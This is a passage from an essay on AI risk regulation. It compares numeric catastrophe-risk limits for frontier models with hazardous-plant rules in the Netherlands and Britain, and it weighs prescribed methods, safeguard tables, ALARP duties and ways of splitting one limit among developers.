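The developer could meet the limit without extreme assumptions. It could argue for 30 attempts, a 0.005 chance of usable help and a 5 × 10^-5 added chance of catastrophe, which multiply to 7.5 × 10^-6. Each input is well within the range of uncertainty, so the regulator could not show that it was wrong.

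The errors may also go in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. In the invented case, a more helpful model might attract more attackers, so the first two estimates could both be too low.

Plant estimates can also be wrong by a factor of ten, but engineers have some records of burst tanks and broken pipes. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, though Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers could test parts of the calculation. To test the second estimate, researchers could give one group of novices access to a model and measure how much further that group gets than a group without it.

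Analysts can only add up the attack routes they have thought of. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore give a lower bound on the risk, but a limit requires an upper bound. Even if everyone accepted an estimate of 7.5 × 10^-6 for the listed routes, the total risk could still exceed 10^-5.

### Three ways to decide it

A regulator following the Dutch approach would prescribe the method. It could fix the number of attempts at 100 and the added chance of catastrophe at 10^-4 for every developer, and take the chance of usable help from a standard test. The model's calculated risk would be 10^-4, so it would fail. If the developer blocked 90% of the usable help, the risk would fall to 10^-5 and the model would just pass. Developers could predict the regulator's decision, and a court could check it.

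But the true risk could be 100 times higher if both fixed values were ten times too low. The developer would also get no credit for a measure outside the formula, such as paying for better DNA screening, just as the company in the plant example got none for better corrosion inspections.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible starting point for an official method. It adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace into a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can use to combine the risks into a report card. According to Jackson and colleagues, its estimates come in bands. A regulator would have to decide what happens when a band straddles the limit. Jackson and colleagues also expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does.

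The regulator could instead use a table of safeguards, like the Dutch table of distances for propane tanks. The table might require vetted customers, monitoring and secure weights for any model that completes the simulated network attack. The model in the example could go ahead once inspectors had confirmed that these safeguards worked, without anyone calculating its risk.

Anterola and colleagues propose a similar trigger, under which a model that completes the full attack even once within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. They intend it as a minimum standard, not a rule for deciding releases. The trigger would have treated two models from April 2026 alike. GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's cyber threshold, which triggered extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

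A table does not show whether the remaining risk is below 10^-5, and it does not cover abilities that its writers did not foresee. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numeric threshold.

An ALARP duty would ask whether the developer could reasonably do more. Suppose a safeguard blocks 90% of the usable help and each catastrophe kills exactly 1,000 people. At the central estimate, the safeguard prevents 0.09 deaths a year. With £3 million for each death prevented and a proportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to:

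0.09 × £3 million × 10 = £2.7 million a year

The same uncertainty applies here, so the justified cost ranges from £2,700 to £2.7 billion a year. A £20 million safeguard would be optional at the central estimate and compulsory near the top of the range. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty.

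ALARP would therefore depend on good practice. The developer would have to match the best safeguards in the industry, and the duty would become stricter as those safeguards improved. However, a regulator who relied on ALARP alone might have to allow the model at a risk of 10^-4 once the developer had taken every reasonable measure. AI developers are also still working out which safeguards are effective, whereas the chemical industry has had decades to agree on good practice.

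### Dividing one limit among developers

People care about the total risk from AI, so a regulator might want the limit of 10^-5 to cover all developers together. With five developers, equal shares would be 2 × 10^-6 each. If a sixth company entered the market, the regulator would have to either keep it out or cut everyone's share to about 1.7 × 10^-6, which could put existing models in breach. The regulator could instead set shares in proportion to use, much as the British committee scaled the Canvey Island risk by tonnage. That would favour the largest companies, and use is a poor guide to danger because a popular model may be harmless.

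American rocket launch rules provide a precedent for splitting a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators once allowed a risk of 30 × 10^-6 from each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these with a single combined limit of 10^-4, which is about the same total. This worked because the three risks simply add up. An attacker can choose which AI model to use, so the risks from competing models can't be added in the same way.

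In the invented case, suppose the 100 attempts are spread across five developers and each model's safeguards reduce the chance of usable help to 0.001. The total risk is 10^-5, which meets the limit. Then one developer weakens its safeguards, the chance of usable help from its model rises to 0.01, and all the attackers switch to it. The total risk rises to 10^-4, although the other four developers have done nothing wrong.

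The opposite problem arises if all five models are equally helpful to attackers. Withdrawing one changes nothing, because the attackers use another. Each developer could truthfully claim that its model adds no risk, even if the five together add 10^-4. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem in its framework. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company expects its measures to protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

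A regulator would also have to choose a baseline for measuring the risk each model adds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the total risk can grow unnoticed if developers compare each new model with those already on the market. If each release may add 10^-5 a year to the existing risk, ten releases can add 10^-4 without anyone breaking the rule. A regulator could instead compare every model with a world without AI, but Jackson and colleagues expect this baseline to become harder to estimate as attackers come to use AI routinely.

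Models may also fail together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) lists simultaneous failures across several models among the ways severe harm could arise. If two developers' models share a flaw and each model causes 500 deaths on the same day, society suffers one disaster with 1,000 deaths, but separate FN curves for the two developers would show only accidents with 500 deaths.

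These examples suggest that a regulator should assign each developer duties rather than a share of the total permitted risk. It could estimate the combined risk of each attack route across all models, then require the same minimum safeguards from every developer whose model has the relevant ability. The Dutch safety contour around a whole industrial area works in a similar way. A new developer would have to meet the same standard but would not reduce the risk allowed to others.

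### The arguments, tested against the plants

Koessler and colleagues argue for setting a threshold before a company has a model to sell, and the Dutch experience supports this. Authorities had to apply the limit on individual risk, but they often treated societal risk, which they only had to justify, as less urgent. However, the Dutch limit binds public bodies that do not profit from the plant, a protection that would be missing if each AI developer applied a limit to itself.

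Koessler and colleagues also argue that a risk limit lets companies find their own ways to become safer, because the regulator does not prescribe the safeguards. The evidence from hazardous plants is less encouraging. The Dutch method gave companies little credit for extra safety measures, and the French method relied more on operators' judgement. An AI regulator would face the same trade-off between giving companies credit for their own safeguards and limiting its reliance on their judgement.

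Risk estimates can also help compare dangers and safeguards. *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes risk thresholds as the most direct link to a model's effects on society, though hard to implement at present. The comparisons may be more reliable than the estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models could give different estimates of the expected damage but still show that the same one of three measures would reduce it most. The European teams that assessed the same ammonia store likewise agreed more about which accidents were most likely than about how often they would happen. This supports using risk estimates to choose safeguards more than it supports using them to pass or fail a model.

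The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Defenders can point out that the Dutch limit was legally enforceable for years despite old and sparse failure data, though this does not show that it kept people safe. An error would also matter more for AI, because wrongly approving the release of a model's weights would create a worldwide danger, and the regulator could not undo the decision. When a Dutch contour is too small, the people in danger live within a few kilometres of the plant, and an authority can still order a new valve or buy out the homes.

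An AI regulator could reduce the temptation to produce low estimates by requiring a single program for calculating risk, as the Netherlands did, and by running its own tests. It would still depend on developers for much of the evidence about how people use the models.

Critics can also point out that the plant rules changed slowly. Dutch researchers were still re-examining the LPG accident frequencies in 2025, 15 years after members of parliament questioned the calculations. AI developers replace their models within months, so a method that took this long to revise would apply to systems that few people still used. But if the regulator revised it several times a year, companies would lose much of the legal certainty that makes a prescribed method attractive.

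Finally, a country that enforces a limit alone may lose business to countries that do not, as the British chemical industry feared. A chemical plant that moves abroad no longer threatens its former neighbours, but an AI model released abroad can still help someone attack people in the country with the limit. A national limit on AI would therefore protect residents much less than one on chemical plants, unless other countries adopted similar rules.
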